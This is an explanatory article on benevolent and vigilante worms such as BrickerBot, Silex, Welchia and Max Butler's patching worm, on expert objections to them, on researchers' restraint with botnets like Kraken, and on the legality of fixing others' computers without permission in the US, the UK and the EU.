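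Mirai had lost most of its devices by the end of February, three weeks before Radware first saw BrickerBot. Janit0r was already active then, but in April he said he was "by no means claiming credit" for Mirai's weakness in the first quarter. By December he was citing Akamai's figures for that quarter as "concrete justification" for his work. His April statement is more believable because he had less to defend then.

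Any effect BrickerBot had did not last. In the weeks before Janit0r retired, a new version of Mirai called Satori grew quickly by exploiting a single newly discovered flaw, and he admitted that his work had been "only a temporary band-aid". In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues tracked infections until May 2020 and still found Mirai's relatives among the dominant families of device malware. Nearly ten years after Mirai, Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reported that attackers still widely exploit devices with default passwords.

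### Silex, 2019

BrickerBot's method can also be used without a protective motive. In June 2019, a teenager using the name Light released an imitation called Silex. Larry Cashdollar, the Akamai researcher who found it, said in TechWarm's *New Silex malware is bricking IoT devices across the globe* that it logged in to devices with known default passwords, destroyed their storage and network settings, and shut them down. Owners would probably think the hardware had failed. According to Xpertfeed's *New Silex malware is bricking IoT devices, has scary plans* (2019), Light planned to make Silex more destructive by adding BrickerBot's original functions and every public exploit that Mirai used.

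## Why do security practitioners reject benevolent worms?

Most security practitioners had rejected benevolent worms long before BrickerBot began wiping cameras. They object that such a program copies itself and that it enters machines without their owners' consent. These objections are separate, since an update that subscribers' computers pass to one another copies itself with permission, and a researcher can clean an infected machine over the network without permission and without copying anything. Both sides have often confused the two objections and so failed to address each other's arguments.

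### Twelve objections

Bontchev compiled the fullest list of objections. In about 1993 he asked readers of Virus-L, an electronic forum on computer viruses, for every reason they could think of against "beneficial" viruses. He condensed the answers into six technical reasons, four ethical and legal, and two psychological. Because he asked only for objections, the list shows their range but not how many people held them.

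Some objections would mostly disappear if the owner agreed to the program, and others if the program did not copy itself.

| Objection | Concern | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | The author cannot predict which machines the program will reach | Replication |
| Recognition | Antivirus software cannot reliably tell good viruses from bad ones | Both |
| Resource wasting | Copies use up disk space, memory and processor time | Replication |
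| Bug containment | The author cannot recall or correct copies already released | Replication |
| Compatibility | The program may stop other software from working | Consent |
| Effectiveness | A program that does not copy itself could do the same job | Replication |
| Unauthorised modification | The author changes other people's data | Consent |
| Copyright and ownership | A changed program may lose its maker's support | Consent |
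| Possible misuse | An attacker could add harmful code and use the virus to carry it | Replication |
| Responsibility | Writers of harmful viruses gain an excuse | Neither |
| Trust | Owners no longer feel in control of their machines | Consent |
| Negative meaning | People will not accept anything called a virus | Neither |

Compatibility is listed under consent because an owner who knows what else runs on the machine can check for conflicts first. Bontchev's group had seen the copyright problem in practice. A fairly harmless virus infected the computer of a lawyer with poor eyesight, who relied on special software to enlarge the text on his screen. The software's maker refused to help him until he had removed the virus and reinstalled the program from clean originals.

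A virus that asks for consent before it infects a program can cause harm by making the program wait. Bontchev gives the example of a hospital computer that controls life-critical equipment. A program on it has to run urgently for the first time since the virus arrived, and the virus holds it up while displaying a request for permission to infect it. If nobody is there to answer, the delay could kill the patient.

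Bontchev then checked four proposed viruses against the list. One that hunted other viruses failed on ten of the twelve points. Another encrypted the user's disk, but it was so slow while infecting that it was practical only with automatic copying switched off, which made it an ordinary encryption program. Fred Cohen's maintenance virus did best, because it ran only where an administrator had placed a particular file to allow it. But the virus checked only the file's name, and an attacker could easily have altered the virus itself. It also deleted temporary files, which each machine could have done on a schedule without a virus.

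### The worm Bontchev would accept

Bontchev thought people had been wrong to start with a real virus and add something useful to it. He proposed starting with a useful program that broke none of the twelve conditions, and only then asking whether making it copy itself would improve it.

In Bontchev's scheme, a company places its worm in a public repository and announces the public key for checking its signature. An administrator who wants the worm posts a signed invitation, and the nearest repository sends a copy. The copy and the receiving machine verify each other's identity before installation. With the administrator's agreement, the new copy can then answer invitations from nearby sites. The worm does nothing without an invitation, modifies no other program, keeps one copy on each machine and shuts down when the administrator sends a signed order. He also advised against calling it a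 virus.

Bontchev believed a simpler version was already in use. A company with thousands of networked PCs requires each of them to run the latest virus scanner. When someone logs in, the scanner software on the server checks the PC's version, offers an update, copies the new parts across and restarts the machine. This counts as a virus under Cohen's broad definition, and Bontchev thought it met all twelve of his conditions. Anyone who refuses the update loses access to the network, so their consent is not entirely free, but the company owns the network and can set its terms. The University of Connecticut made a similar demand of its students in 2003.

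Bontchev's two examples meet the objections because they don't break into computers. This makes them much like ordinary software updates, and probably few of the people who answered him on Virus-L would have called them viruses.

### Why a good installer makes a bad worm

Schneier (2003) published the best-known argument against benevolent worms a month after Welchia appeared, developing an essay he had written with Elizabeth Zwicky in 2000. He objects that a worm replaces the tedious work of persuading people to install patches, which is how an administrator gets their consent, with a technical problem. He acknowledges that avoiding this work is part of the appeal, along with the poetry of turning a weapon against itself and the fun of designing worms.

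Schneier writes that a good installer lets people choose options, adapts to the machine, is easy to stop or remove, and leaves a clear record of what it installed where. A successful worm is small, runs without the user's consent and keeps spreading until something halts it. These requirements conflict, because a worm that waits for consent before installing anything spreads more slowly, and one that carries code for undoing its changes is bigger. Aitel conceded that the controls on his nematodes involve the same tradeoff.

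Schneier adds that worms are very hard to debug. Some viruses that were meant to spread harmlessly did damage because of bugs, and some worms that were meant to do damage turned out to be harmless. He finds the second group more revealing, presumably because careless good intentions can't explain it. He says any administrator who distributes software automatically has broken hundreds of machines with one press of a button. With an ordinary tool, the administrator can at least stop the distribution. He cites no measurements for this, but Welchia's failed patches and the crashed Altos at Xerox fit it well.

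Schneier goes too far when he calls viral propagation "inherently bad" whatever the program does on arrival. Taken literally, that would condemn Bontchev's scanner update and any system in which subscribers' computers pass patches to one another. He applied the argument too broadly in December 2005, when he reprinted the essay in response to a magazine report on a paper about decoy computers that would detect a virus and send out a countermeasure. Nicholas Weaver replied underneath that this looked to him like patch distribution by consent. Eran Shir, who co-wrote the paper, then explained that it proposed sending only a small data file for recognising the virus, not a worm or a patch. Schneier's readers made a similar complaint about his response to the Microsoft research in 2008.

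The trade-off holds for a program that has to break in, since it must be small enough to fit through the security hole and fast enough to get there first, but a program that the owner has already let in has neither limit. Schneier strongly recommends automatic updates for people who cannot manage their own computers. He expects these updates to break a system occasionally, and expects someone eventually to install malware through them, but he thinks leaving the systems unpatched is worse. So he accepts remote changes that nobody checks individually, as long as the owner has agreed to them.

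### Mistakes that spread

Weaver and Ellis focus on what happens when a worm has the wrong targets. They compare it with a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks a list of addresses for weaknesses from one place. If the scanner's list contains a wrong address, it only probes one machine it should have left alone. A worm with the same wrong entry infects that machine, and every copy it makes carries the error further.

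Their example is a laptop that moves between networks. Offices and homes reuse the same private network addresses, so a company's printer may have the same address as a machine in a hospital. Suppose a company releases a worm programmed to attack only the company's private addresses, and an employee takes an infected laptop to the hospital. The worm can then attack any hospital machine that has one of those addresses.

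Aitel writes in his slides that a person who runs exploits by hand usually knows whose network the target is on and can check every step, so mistakes tend to be small, but a worm has to work out where it is from outside clues. He thought this problem was hard but "not impossible", and his permission server was one way to address it.

Weaver and Ellis reply that there is no good reason to release a benevolent worm. If its author has legitimate control of the machines, the author can install patch-management software, which reaches only those machines. If the author does not have legitimate control, releasing the worm is a crime. Weaver and Ellis conclude that white worms pose an unacceptable risk "without exception", and call on their colleagues to discourage even considering them.

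The second half of the dilemma is strong, but the first is weaker than it looks, because Aitel's permission server needs no software on the target machine. A company may know which addresses it owns without knowing what is connected to them, and it can't install software on a machine it hasn't found. Weaver and Ellis would refuse a connection to any machine that isn't running the required software. That works on a well-run network, but Aitel was writing about badly documented ones, and bringing those up to standard is expensive. The laptop is still a good reason not to use a worm for that.

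### Researchers who could have cleaned a botnet

Experts have also refused to clean machines they could reach directly, which the objections to copying don't explain. In 2008 Cody Pierce and Pedram Amini, researchers at the security company TippingPoint, found a way to take over Kraken, a spam botnet of about 400,000 computers. Naraine (2008) reported in *Kraken Botnet Infiltration Triggers Ethics Debate* that infected machines looked for their operator's server by trying a series of internet names that changed in a predictable way. Pierce and Amini worked out the series, registered some of the names and waited for the machines to connect. In seven days their server received more than 1.8 million requests, mostly from home broadband users in the United States, Britain, Spain and Central America.

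The researchers could have used Kraken's built-in update command to remove the malware from each machine that connected. Pierce said that cutting the machines off from their operator would have taken "one more click of a button". He and Amini were in favor of doing it. Pierce argued that you don't just look away when someone is driving wildly and endangering everyone else.

David Endler, TippingPoint's director of security research, disagreed. He told eWeek that the company could not know what it would be modifying, and asked what would happen if one of the machines was running someone's life support. Seeing a burglar break a window, he said, doesn't entitle you to break another and follow him in. Andrew Hay of Q1 Labs, another security company, said he could not in good conscience send any command to a machine without its user's knowledge and approval. TippingPoint left the computers alone,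 and Endler gave liability as one of the main reasons.

Endler's fear resembles Bontchev's hospital example, but nothing in the Kraken plan would have copied itself. The researchers would have sent one command to each machine that contacted them, and could have stopped at any time. The plan therefore avoids the objections about control and bug containment, but not those about consent, unknown machines and liability for mistakes. The life-support example is also open to question, because a computer that keeps a patient alive is already in danger if a spammer can install programs on it. But if the patient died after TippingPoint sent its command, TippingPoint would be held responsible.

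A team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, also sent no commands to infected machines while inside Torpig, a botnet that collected financial data, according to Dark Reading's *More Researchers Going On The Offensive To Kill Botnets*. The team contacted the FBI and the Defense Department so that officials would not mistake the research for an attack.

In 2012 another group took a middle course with Kelihos.B, which sent spam and stole passwords and Bitcoin wallets. The group included the security companies Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and Dell SecureWorks, and volunteers from the Honeynet Project, a research organisation. Each infected computer kept a list of others through which it received orders. The group put false entries in these lists so that the computers connected to a server it controlled, where the operator could not reach them. Dittrich (2012), in *FAQ on Kelihos.B/Hlux.B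 sinkholing*, says that the group tested the method beforehand and made no changes to the infected machines. The method did change the malware's own list, but not the owner's files or software. A response team would receive the addresses of infected machines and contact the owners, who were responsible for cleaning up.

Because of this restraint, the malware stayed on the machines until their owners acted. Dittrich also expected the operators to build a new botnet, since they had done so after takedowns in 2010 and 2011, the second time within months. Cleaning every machine would not have prevented that, because in the 2011 case they had paid others to install the new version. Seltzer (2008) argued in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea* that removing Kraken would have done little good without patches and protective software, because many of the users would soon have infected themselves again. But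 a stranger who also installed those would be more likely to break something.

### Quarantine and its limits

*Up With Good Worms* (Rapoza, 2003), a column in the trade magazine eWeek, is the fullest published defence of benevolent worms. It appeared in April 2003, four months before Welchia. Rapoza wanted trusted organisations, such as the incident-response coordinator CERT, rather than strangers to release worms like Cheese. In his view, owners who had ignored a patch for months had "abdicated responsibility" for their systems. He compared them to someone who catches SARS, the disease then spreading in Asia, and coughs in crowded theatres, and argued that nobody would accept "it's my body" as a reason to refuse quarantine.

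Rapoza also answered the practical objections. He accepted that a good worm might break something on a machine, but he preferred a badly managed computer with a few more problems to one that criminals could use against the whole internet. He said worms ran out of control only because nobody had yet designed one properly, with expert review, an expiry date and limits on its traffic. He thought there would be time to do this because most malicious worms used old holes. Welchia soon provided a partial test. Its expiry date worked, but most of the damage came from the lack of an effective limit on its traffic. This supports Rapoza's case for such controls, though a worm with a traffic limit would also have reached fewer machines before Blaster did.

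Martha Stansell-Gamm, who headed the computer crime section of the US Justice Department, replied a month later in eWeek's *Good Worms Not Mature* (2003). She thought the technical question deserved serious study, although the loudest opponents she had heard were technical experts. Her central point was that nobody may alter a machine without permission. Careless maintenance is not permission, and if it were, everybody would have it, including people with worse intentions than CERT's. Permission could come from the owner, for instance through an internet provider's terms of service, or from a government. Quarantine also needs a government's permission, because only people with public authority can impose it, and they must follow objective standards.

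The quarantine analogy has another weakness. Quarantine keeps people who are or may be infectious away from others without altering their bodies. A patching worm enters and changes machines that are merely vulnerable. That is closer to compulsory vaccination by an anonymous stranger, which is much harder to defend. Disconnecting an infected machine from the network is more like quarantine.

In the comments under Schneier's 2008 post, a reader signing as Dave C defended patching without consent as a reasonable compromise. He compared an unpatched server to a pile of old tyres in a front yard, which a government can remove after several warnings and a lawsuit. He argued that this procedure wouldn't work for unpatched machines because there are far too many of them and each does little harm by itself, and he thought cutting off the owner's internet connection was too harsh. He may be right that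 the usual procedure is impractical, but that is an argument for a simpler procedure run by someone accountable, and it doesn't justify letting anyone who can write a worm do the job.

### "It was open to attack anyway"

Another reader of Schneier's post, Ryan, offered what may be the best argument for benevolent worms. A helpful worm uses the same hole as a harmful one, so it reaches only machines that a harmful worm would have reached. The owner is therefore no worse off, and the machine may end up safe. Ryan was playing devil's advocate and did not endorse anyone who might release such a worm.

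The argument for a benevolent worm assumes that the harmful worm would have reached the same machines. If a harmful worm would infect 60% of vulnerable machines before their owners patched them, and a helpful worm reaches 90%, then at least 30% of these machines suffer a break-in they would otherwise have escaped. The Navy's network was in this position in 2003, because its antivirus software had kept Blaster out.

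Some owners also leave machines unpatched on purpose. Bob, a reader who develops software, kept an old iMac on an early version of its operating system so that he could copy the behaviour of a program that ran on it. Updating the machine would have spoiled his work. He had switched off automatic updates on all his machines and usually waited a week or more to see whether a new patch caused trouble. A worm that found the iMac would have treated it as neglected.

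A friendly worm can harm people whose own machines are secure. Welchia's pings, for example, overloaded routers that also served people who had patched everything. Naraine (2004), in *It is Time for Some 'Friendly' Worms*, said that anyone with a secure network had nothing to fear from a friendly worm, but that is true only if the worm affects nothing except the machines it enters.

Brad Templeton, also commenting on Schneier's post, suggested a "red flag" worm that would change nothing and only tell users that their machines were vulnerable and where to find the patch. He thought this would answer most of the practical objections, though not the objection in principle. It would avoid bad patches and forced restarts, but the worm would still have to enter each machine and use it to find others, so the scanning traffic and targeting errors would remain. It also couldn't display its message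 on routers or cameras, which have no screen.

Schneier's post also links to a proposal by John Aycock and Alana Maurushat for using benevolent worms to test internet censorship. With a worm, nobody has to request a banned page in person, which can be dangerous in a country that censors the internet. But the requests would come from infected computers, and the police might well visit their owners. Consent is a harder problem here than with patching, because the owners take on the risk while other people get most of the benefit.

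### How consistent is the rejection?

Antivirus researchers have consistently rejected benevolent worms. WeLiveSecurity wrote in 2008 that they generally react to the idea with distaste. Cobb and Lee (2014) said in *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* that they had seen no change in the consensus since Bontchev's paper, and recommended his twelve objections as a checklist for governments considering using malicious code. Both worked for ESET, so they knew the field well but also had an interest in people buying protection. Juan Tapiador wrote on his blog 3OHA in 2022 that most researchers still considered a "good virus" a contradiction in terms, and that such worms had never proved really useful. Nobody seems to have surveyed practitioners, so this evidence consists of the impressions of people in the field.

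People nevertheless keep proposing the idea. Seltzer (2005) complained in *Return of the Anti-Zombies* that every six months or so somebody thought they had invented it. When news of Aitel's nematodes reached a security mailing list that October, JP (2005) suggested that patching the systems would be better, and Roland Dobbins, who said he respected Aitel, called him "dead wrong".

Most of the dissenters defended something narrower than Welchia. Cohen, who still believed in benevolent viruses when USC Viterbi profiled him in 2014, wanted them to do work that administrators would otherwise do by hand. Aitel wanted worms on networks where the operator had permission. Rapoza disapproved of vigilantes, and Naraine wanted new laws and internet provider contracts in which customers agreed to automatic patching. It is hard to see why a provider would still need a worm once customers had agreed.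 It is fair to say that practitioners consistently reject worms that strangers release without permission, and very few published writers have defended them.

Opinion is more divided on cleaning machines that are already infected. Pierce and Amini favoured it, although their company decided against it. Researchers at the University of Bonn argued in *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures* that reacting to incidents was often not enough and that defenders had to act against botnets first, though they acknowledged the legal and ethical questions. Security people interviewed for *Is it Right For Hackers to Fight Fire With Fire?* disagreed, for different reasons, about whether hackers should dismantle the Storm botnet. Ken Dunham of the security company iSight Partners warned that removing the malware from a working server might crash it, and that whoever did so might be liable.

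### Devices that nobody maintains

Most of these arguments assume a computer whose owner or administrator might have installed the patch. Several lose force for a cheap camera that nobody has touched since it was set up. The camera has no antivirus software to raise a false alarm, and its maker may have stopped supporting it, in which case the owner has no support to lose. Cameras of the same model and software version are nearly identical, so a repair can be tested far more thoroughly than one for office PCs. The effectiveness objection weakens most. Bontchev's respondents said that a program that does not copy itself could do the same job, and Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management, but neither helps if nobody has installed such a program or is going to.

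Other objections get stronger. If a repair goes wrong, no administrator will notice, and the owner may not know how to restore the device. Containing bugs therefore matters more than on an office network, where staff know when something has broken. The worm's author also can't tell what a device is for, as Janit0r discovered when he found login names that suggested airports. If the author keeps control of the devices to correct mistakes, he must keep a key that someone could steal.

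Consent is the most difficult issue. The owner of a neglected camera has probably never heard that it needs a repair, and might well agree to one if asked. But, as with the household's router, an outsider cannot tell neglect from a deliberate choice like Bob's. That uncertainty is a reason to ask first, but nobody has a practical way to ask the owners of millions of anonymous devices.

Seltzer called benevolent worms illegal and immoral, but he did not think infected machines should be left free to attack other people. He wrote in 2008 that if anyone was to take them offline without their owners' consent, it should be a government. But botnets cross borders, and he did not trust the United Nations with people's computers. He admitted that he didn't know how to resolve this.

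## Is it legal to fix someone else's computer without permission?

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, breaking into a stranger's computer to repair it is normally a crime, even if the repair works. A good motive is not a defence, though it may persuade prosecutors not to bring charges or lead to a shorter sentence. Governments sometimes lawfully remove malware from private computers, using court warrants or special powers that a volunteer does not have.

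The rule against fixing someone else's computer without permission applies even to the people who wrote the software. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, relays a story from Justin Cormack about the maintainer of a widely used program. Millions of devices still ran an old, vulnerable version. The maintainer wanted to patch them and was able to, but a lawyer advised that doing so would be illegal.

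### Entering, patching and restarting one router

If a worm gets past the faulty login page of a household's router, installs the maker's patch and restarts the device, the relevant US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The full text is in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The Act covers computers used in interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means any computer connected to the internet. It prohibits intentionally accessing such a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also prohibits causing damage. A person causes damage under the Act by impairing a system, or the software and data on it, in any way, whether they corrupt it or only make it unavailable.

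The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* also treats unauthorised access and impairment as separate offences. A person commits the first by making a computer do something in order to gain access they know is unauthorised. They commit the second by doing something they know is unauthorised, either intending to impair a computer's operation or being reckless about whether it will. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is.

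| What the worm does | US law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the malformed request and gets in | An offence once the worm obtains any information, such as the software version | An offence even if the router rejects the request |
| Installs the patch | Damage only if the patch impairs something | Altering a program counts as access; impairment only if the patch breaks something |
| Restarts the router | Probably damage, because the router is briefly unavailable | Impairment, because a temporary one counts |
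| Breaks into the next router | The same offences again | The same offences again, since the author need not have a particular computer in mind |

The patch is the hardest step to prosecute on its own, because a working patch leaves the router more secure and is hard to call an impairment. But the worm has to break in to install it, which is already an offence. The restart is probably a second offence, because the worm's author programmed it deliberately and the statute covers "any impairment", even a minute or two offline that a jury might think trivial.

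In the US, the maximum sentence for a first offence involving one router is generally a year in prison. Damaging ten computers within a year raises the maximum to ten years if the damage was intentional and five if it was reckless. A worm would pass ten computers in its third round of copying if each copy made two more. In Britain the maximum is two years for unauthorised access and ten for impairing a computer. Since 2015 Britain has also had an offence of causing, or creating a significant risk of, serious damage, which includes disruption of communications, transport or health services. Recklessness is enough for a conviction, and the maximum is 14 years, or life in the gravest cases. Anyone who released a worm like Welchia today, knowing that the original disrupted an airline's check-in counters, would risk that charge.

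None of these offences requires malice, but what the author knew does matter. Suppose a company's worm strays into a hospital on an employee's laptop, as in Weaver and Ellis's example. The company could argue that it thought it was repairing its own machines, an argument Welchia's author could not make. The argument would be weaker if the company had known the worm might stray, and would probably fail if the company kept the worm running after the hospital complained.

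Countries that join the Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on computer crime, agree to punish intentional access "without right" and the intentional damaging, deletion or alteration of data without right. Because alteration is enough, even a patch that works perfectly can count. A country may narrow these offences, for instance by requiring dishonest intent for access or serious harm for interference with data. EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish similar acts, at least when the case is not minor, and to allow longer sentences when someone interferes with many systems using a tool built for the purpose. Patching thousands of routers would not be a minor case, though patching one might be.

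Some lawyers wanted to go further. Kelman (1997), in *The Regulation of Virus Research and the Prosecution for Unlawful Research*, argued that writing a virus should itself be a crime and that virus writers should always face extradition. He compared good viruses to high-alumina cement, which is safe if builders mix and cure it properly, but which Britain banned from construction because builders make mistakes. He relied on Bontchev for the claim that no virus can be safe, although Bontchev had described a worm he would accept. Britain has since gone part of the way by making it an offence to supply a program believing that somebody is likely to use it to break into computers. That offence might have worried the programmers who published Code Green and CRClean without releasing the worms.

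### Max Butler's worm

The closest real case is the prosecution of Max Butler, a Californian security consultant also known as Max Vision. In the spring of 1998, researchers announced a hole in BIND, a program many servers used to translate internet names into addresses. A patch was available, but a month later Air Force systems, nuclear laboratories and several federal departments were still vulnerable, according to an FBI affidavit quoted in The Register's *Whitehat hacker made FBI patsy*. A hacker group called ADM then published a worm that exploited the hole. Butler modified it to download and install the official patch on each machine it entered, but his version also left a backdoor and reported the machine's location to him.

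Vern Paxson was monitoring network traffic for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and part of the nearby university when he saw an attacker hit 13 university computers with a tool that nobody had seen before (Berkeley Lab, 2000). The next day someone used an Air Force computer to attack nine of the laboratory's machines, and staff took them offline. Butler emailed Paxson anonymously, claiming that he meant no damage and wanted to show how vulnerable the internet was. Paxson's records went to federal investigators. The Air Force had meanwhile followed the trail from one of its bases to Butler's home.

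He had been giving the FBI technical information since 1996. When agents searched his home on 2 July 1998, he confessed immediately. His lawyer, Jennifer Granick, later told the court that the FBI had then used him as an undercover informant against a group of telephone hackers. She said this ended when he balked at secretly recording a friend and consulted a lawyer. In March 2000 he faced 15 counts, including computer intrusion and possession of stolen passwords.

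That September, Butler pleaded guilty to one count of unauthorised access that recklessly caused damage, as Reuters' *Ex-FBI Computer Informant Pleads Guilty to Hacking* (2000) reported. The maximum sentence was five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. His motive was irrelevant to that count, because a person can recklessly damage a computer while trying to protect it.

At his sentencing in May 2001, Butler told the judge that he had felt he was "in a race" to close the holes before people with worse intentions used them (Poulsen, 2001, *Eighteen months for 'White Hat' Hacker*). Judge James Ware sentenced him to 18 months in prison, followed by three years of supervision during which he needed permission to use the internet. Ware also ordered him to pay $60,000 and said that others who might follow him needed to know they could go to prison.

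Butler received 18 months, the shortest sentence in the federal guideline range of 18 to 24 months. His motive may have helped, as may letters of support from other security experts, but neither got him below the range. In The Register's *Max Vision begins 18-month term* (2001), he said from jail that he had closed the hole in thousands of systems, "probably tens of thousands". Press accounts mention hundreds of military and contractor computers, which may be only the ones investigators counted.

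Butler's backdoor, which he never explained in court, undermined his story and makes it hard to predict what would happen to someone who only patched. The $60,000 was the government's estimate of what victims had spent, in working hours, on recovering from the attacks. Granick called it inflated, and Ware rejected her argument. But much of that cost would probably have arisen without a backdoor, because an administrator who learns that a stranger has been inside a military server has to check what else the stranger did. Congress now expressly counts the cost of such an assessment as a loss.

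English courts and prosecutors treat motive in much the same way. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance lists factors for deciding whether a prosecution is in the public interest, including the harm to the victim, whether the main purpose was financial gain, and how carefully the offender hid their identity. Someone who released a patching worm would do well on financial gain but often badly on harm and concealment. Welchia, for example, ran under names copied from parts of Windows. Courts also consider motive at sentencing. Glen Mangham pleaded guilty to breaking into Facebook's computers and altering programs there, and received eight months in prison. The Court of Appeal treated motive as relevant, among many other factors, and cut the sentence to four months.

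### Necessity, self-defence and implied consent

Neither the US Act nor the UK Act contains an exception for repairs. Both exempt police and similar authorities acting within their powers, but a volunteer would have to rely on general defences.

Necessity can excuse someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm when there is no lawful way to prevent it. Butler's story of a race was essentially this argument, but he pleaded guilty, so the court never ruled on it. The defence suits a single emergency better than a worm. Someone who disconnects a hacked router while it is flooding a hospital's network, after failing to reach the owner and the internet provider, can point to a particular harm. A worm's author cannot say which machines an attacker would have reached, or show that entering all of them does less damage than the attacker would have done. The author can also usually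 try something lawful instead, such as warning the providers.

Claiming self-defence has a different problem, which is that the owner of an infected router is not the attacker, and the victim can often just block the traffic. CRClean comes closest to self-defence because it would have entered only servers that had attacked it first, but it would still have altered a computer belonging to another victim.

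The argument that owners would agree if asked relies on unspoken consent, which the law recognises only within limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had bombarded his former employer with emails. The English court accepted that people who run an email server ordinarily consent to receiving email, but not to a flood intended to disrupt it. Connecting a router to the internet similarly invites ordinary traffic, but it doesn't invite strangers to change the router's software, and neither does leaving the factory password unchanged. Bisson wrote in *The Hajime IoT worm fights the Mirai botnet* that malware which logs in and changes a device's settings without the user's consent breaks the law, even if it is meant to improve security.

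A doctor treating an unconscious patient might be a better analogy, but the law presumes the patient's consent only when treatment is urgent and the patient can't answer. The owner of a neglected router can answer, although asking millions of owners at once is impractical. If the internet provider owns the router, its consent may matter rather than the household's.

### The policy on good-faith research

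In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely for testing, investigation "and/or correction of" a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the resulting information primarily to make that kind of device, or its users, safer.

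Because the definition includes "correction", it might well cover someone who repairs one device after making sure that nobody depends on it. It fits a patching worm badly, because the worm uses each router to attack the next, so correcting the flaw is not its only purpose there. The worm's author also cannot design it to avoid harm without knowing what the machines do. Butler would not have met the definition because of his backdoor.

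The policy is also weaker than a change in the law. It creates no new rights and does not affect civil lawsuits, according to the law firm Crowell's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy leaves state anti-hacking laws unchanged, some of which are broader than the federal one. The department's announcement is now in its web archive, with a warning that archived information may be outdated.

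Britain plans to write a very narrow defence into the law itself. In May 2026 The Record reported in *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the proposals, that the defence would cover only scanning. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, without confirming or fixing it. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, about 300 people, would qualify. They would have to do the tests personally, and the plans did not address whether work by an AI agent would count. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

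For now, British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. One told The Record that they had admitted to a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may have been right, but researchers and industry groups objected that nobody can run a business or buy insurance on such an assurance.

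### Lawsuits and borders

Even if prosecutors do nothing, the owner of a machine may sue. The US Act gives owners two years to do so, and only for certain kinds of harm, mainly losses of at least $5,000 in a year, interference with medical care, physical injury and a threat to public safety. Damage to ten computers can lengthen a prison sentence but does not by itself allow a lawsuit. To reach the $5,000, prosecutors can add up losses from related attacks on other computers, but private plaintiffs cannot. A household whose router restarted once would therefore have no case under the Act. Sierra Tel's losses would easily have passed the threshold, but the company would have had to find BrickerBot's author and prove that his program, not Mirai, had caused them.

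The Act excludes claims over the negligent design of hardware, software and firmware. If a patching worm ruined a device, the owner could therefore sue the worm's author under the Act, but not the manufacturer that left the security hole. Other laws may allow a claim against the manufacturer. Because trying to repair someone's device can create liability under the Act, TippingPoint's lawyers would have had good reason to worry about Kraken.

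A worm that scans at random crosses borders within minutes, and each country it reaches can apply its own law. US law covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. British law applies if either the offender or the computer was in Britain, and it can also apply to a British citizen who acts abroad if the act is a crime there too. Someone in Spain who released a worm that patched routers in Leeds and Ohio could face charges in all three countries. Permission from one government would not by itself make the act legal in the others.

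In practice, distance and anonymity protect worm writers more than any legal defence does. Butler had neither, since he lived in California and his worm reported back to him. Hajime's author remains anonymous.

### American proposals to license hacking

Some American politicians want to let private companies "hack back", which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes as taking action on someone else's network. Representative Tom Graves introduced a bill in 2017 and again in 2019 that would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. Neither version became law.

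Recent bills would revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. Representative David Schweikert introduced one such bill in August 2025, aimed at foreign scam operations. Uren (2025), in *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, liked the idea in some circumstances but predicted that the bill would not pass as drafted. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported that Congress had taken no action on it by early March 2026. The article also listed the dangers, including harm to innocent people and disruption of police investigations.

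The idea of authorising private hacking gained ground in 2026. The Trump administration's cybersecurity strategy of 6 March proposed a larger role for companies in offensive operations. In July a Senate committee approved a pilot programme for private hacking (Waterman, *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism*, 2026). A week later Senator Mike Lee introduced a broader bill on letters of marque (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026), and Representative Tim Burchett introduced the House version.

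On 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum on foreign cybercrime without going through Congress. It directs the government to authorise vetted companies to spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal groups under federal oversight, according to the law firm Cooley's alert *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Each company would sign a contract with the Justice or Homeland Security department and set aside $1 million in case it failed to meet its obligations, according to KERA News' *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026). The memorandum left the anti-hacking laws unchanged and gave the two departments until mid-October to settle open questions. Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin said these included the companies' legal authority and protection.

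Neither the memorandum nor Lee's bill would legalise a patching worm. Both concern foreign attackers, whereas a patching worm enters the machines of people who have done nothing wrong. These cases overlap when criminals use a botnet, because disrupting it may mean accessing its victims' devices. According to a summary of Lee's bill by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, the letters could not authorise operations against US citizens or entities. A worm that picks addresses at random cannot check its targets' citizenship. A US licence would also be no defence abroad, so a contractor who broke into a router in Leeds would still be committing a crime in Britain.

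## When do governments clean infected computers remotely?

In a remote clean-up, police or other authorities lawfully remove malware from private machines over the network, usually before telling the owners. Governments have done this since at least 2011, mainly when warnings had failed and they could reach the machines through the malware itself. None of the operations described here used a worm.

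### Answering the malware's calls

Computers in a botnet usually contact a server for commands. Police can seize that server, or take over its domain name so that the computers contact a police server instead. If the malware accepts a command to delete itself, police can then send that command to each computer that connects. They don't have to scan for infected computers, and nothing spreads from one computer to another. TippingPoint's researchers could have cleaned the Kraken botnet this way in 2008.

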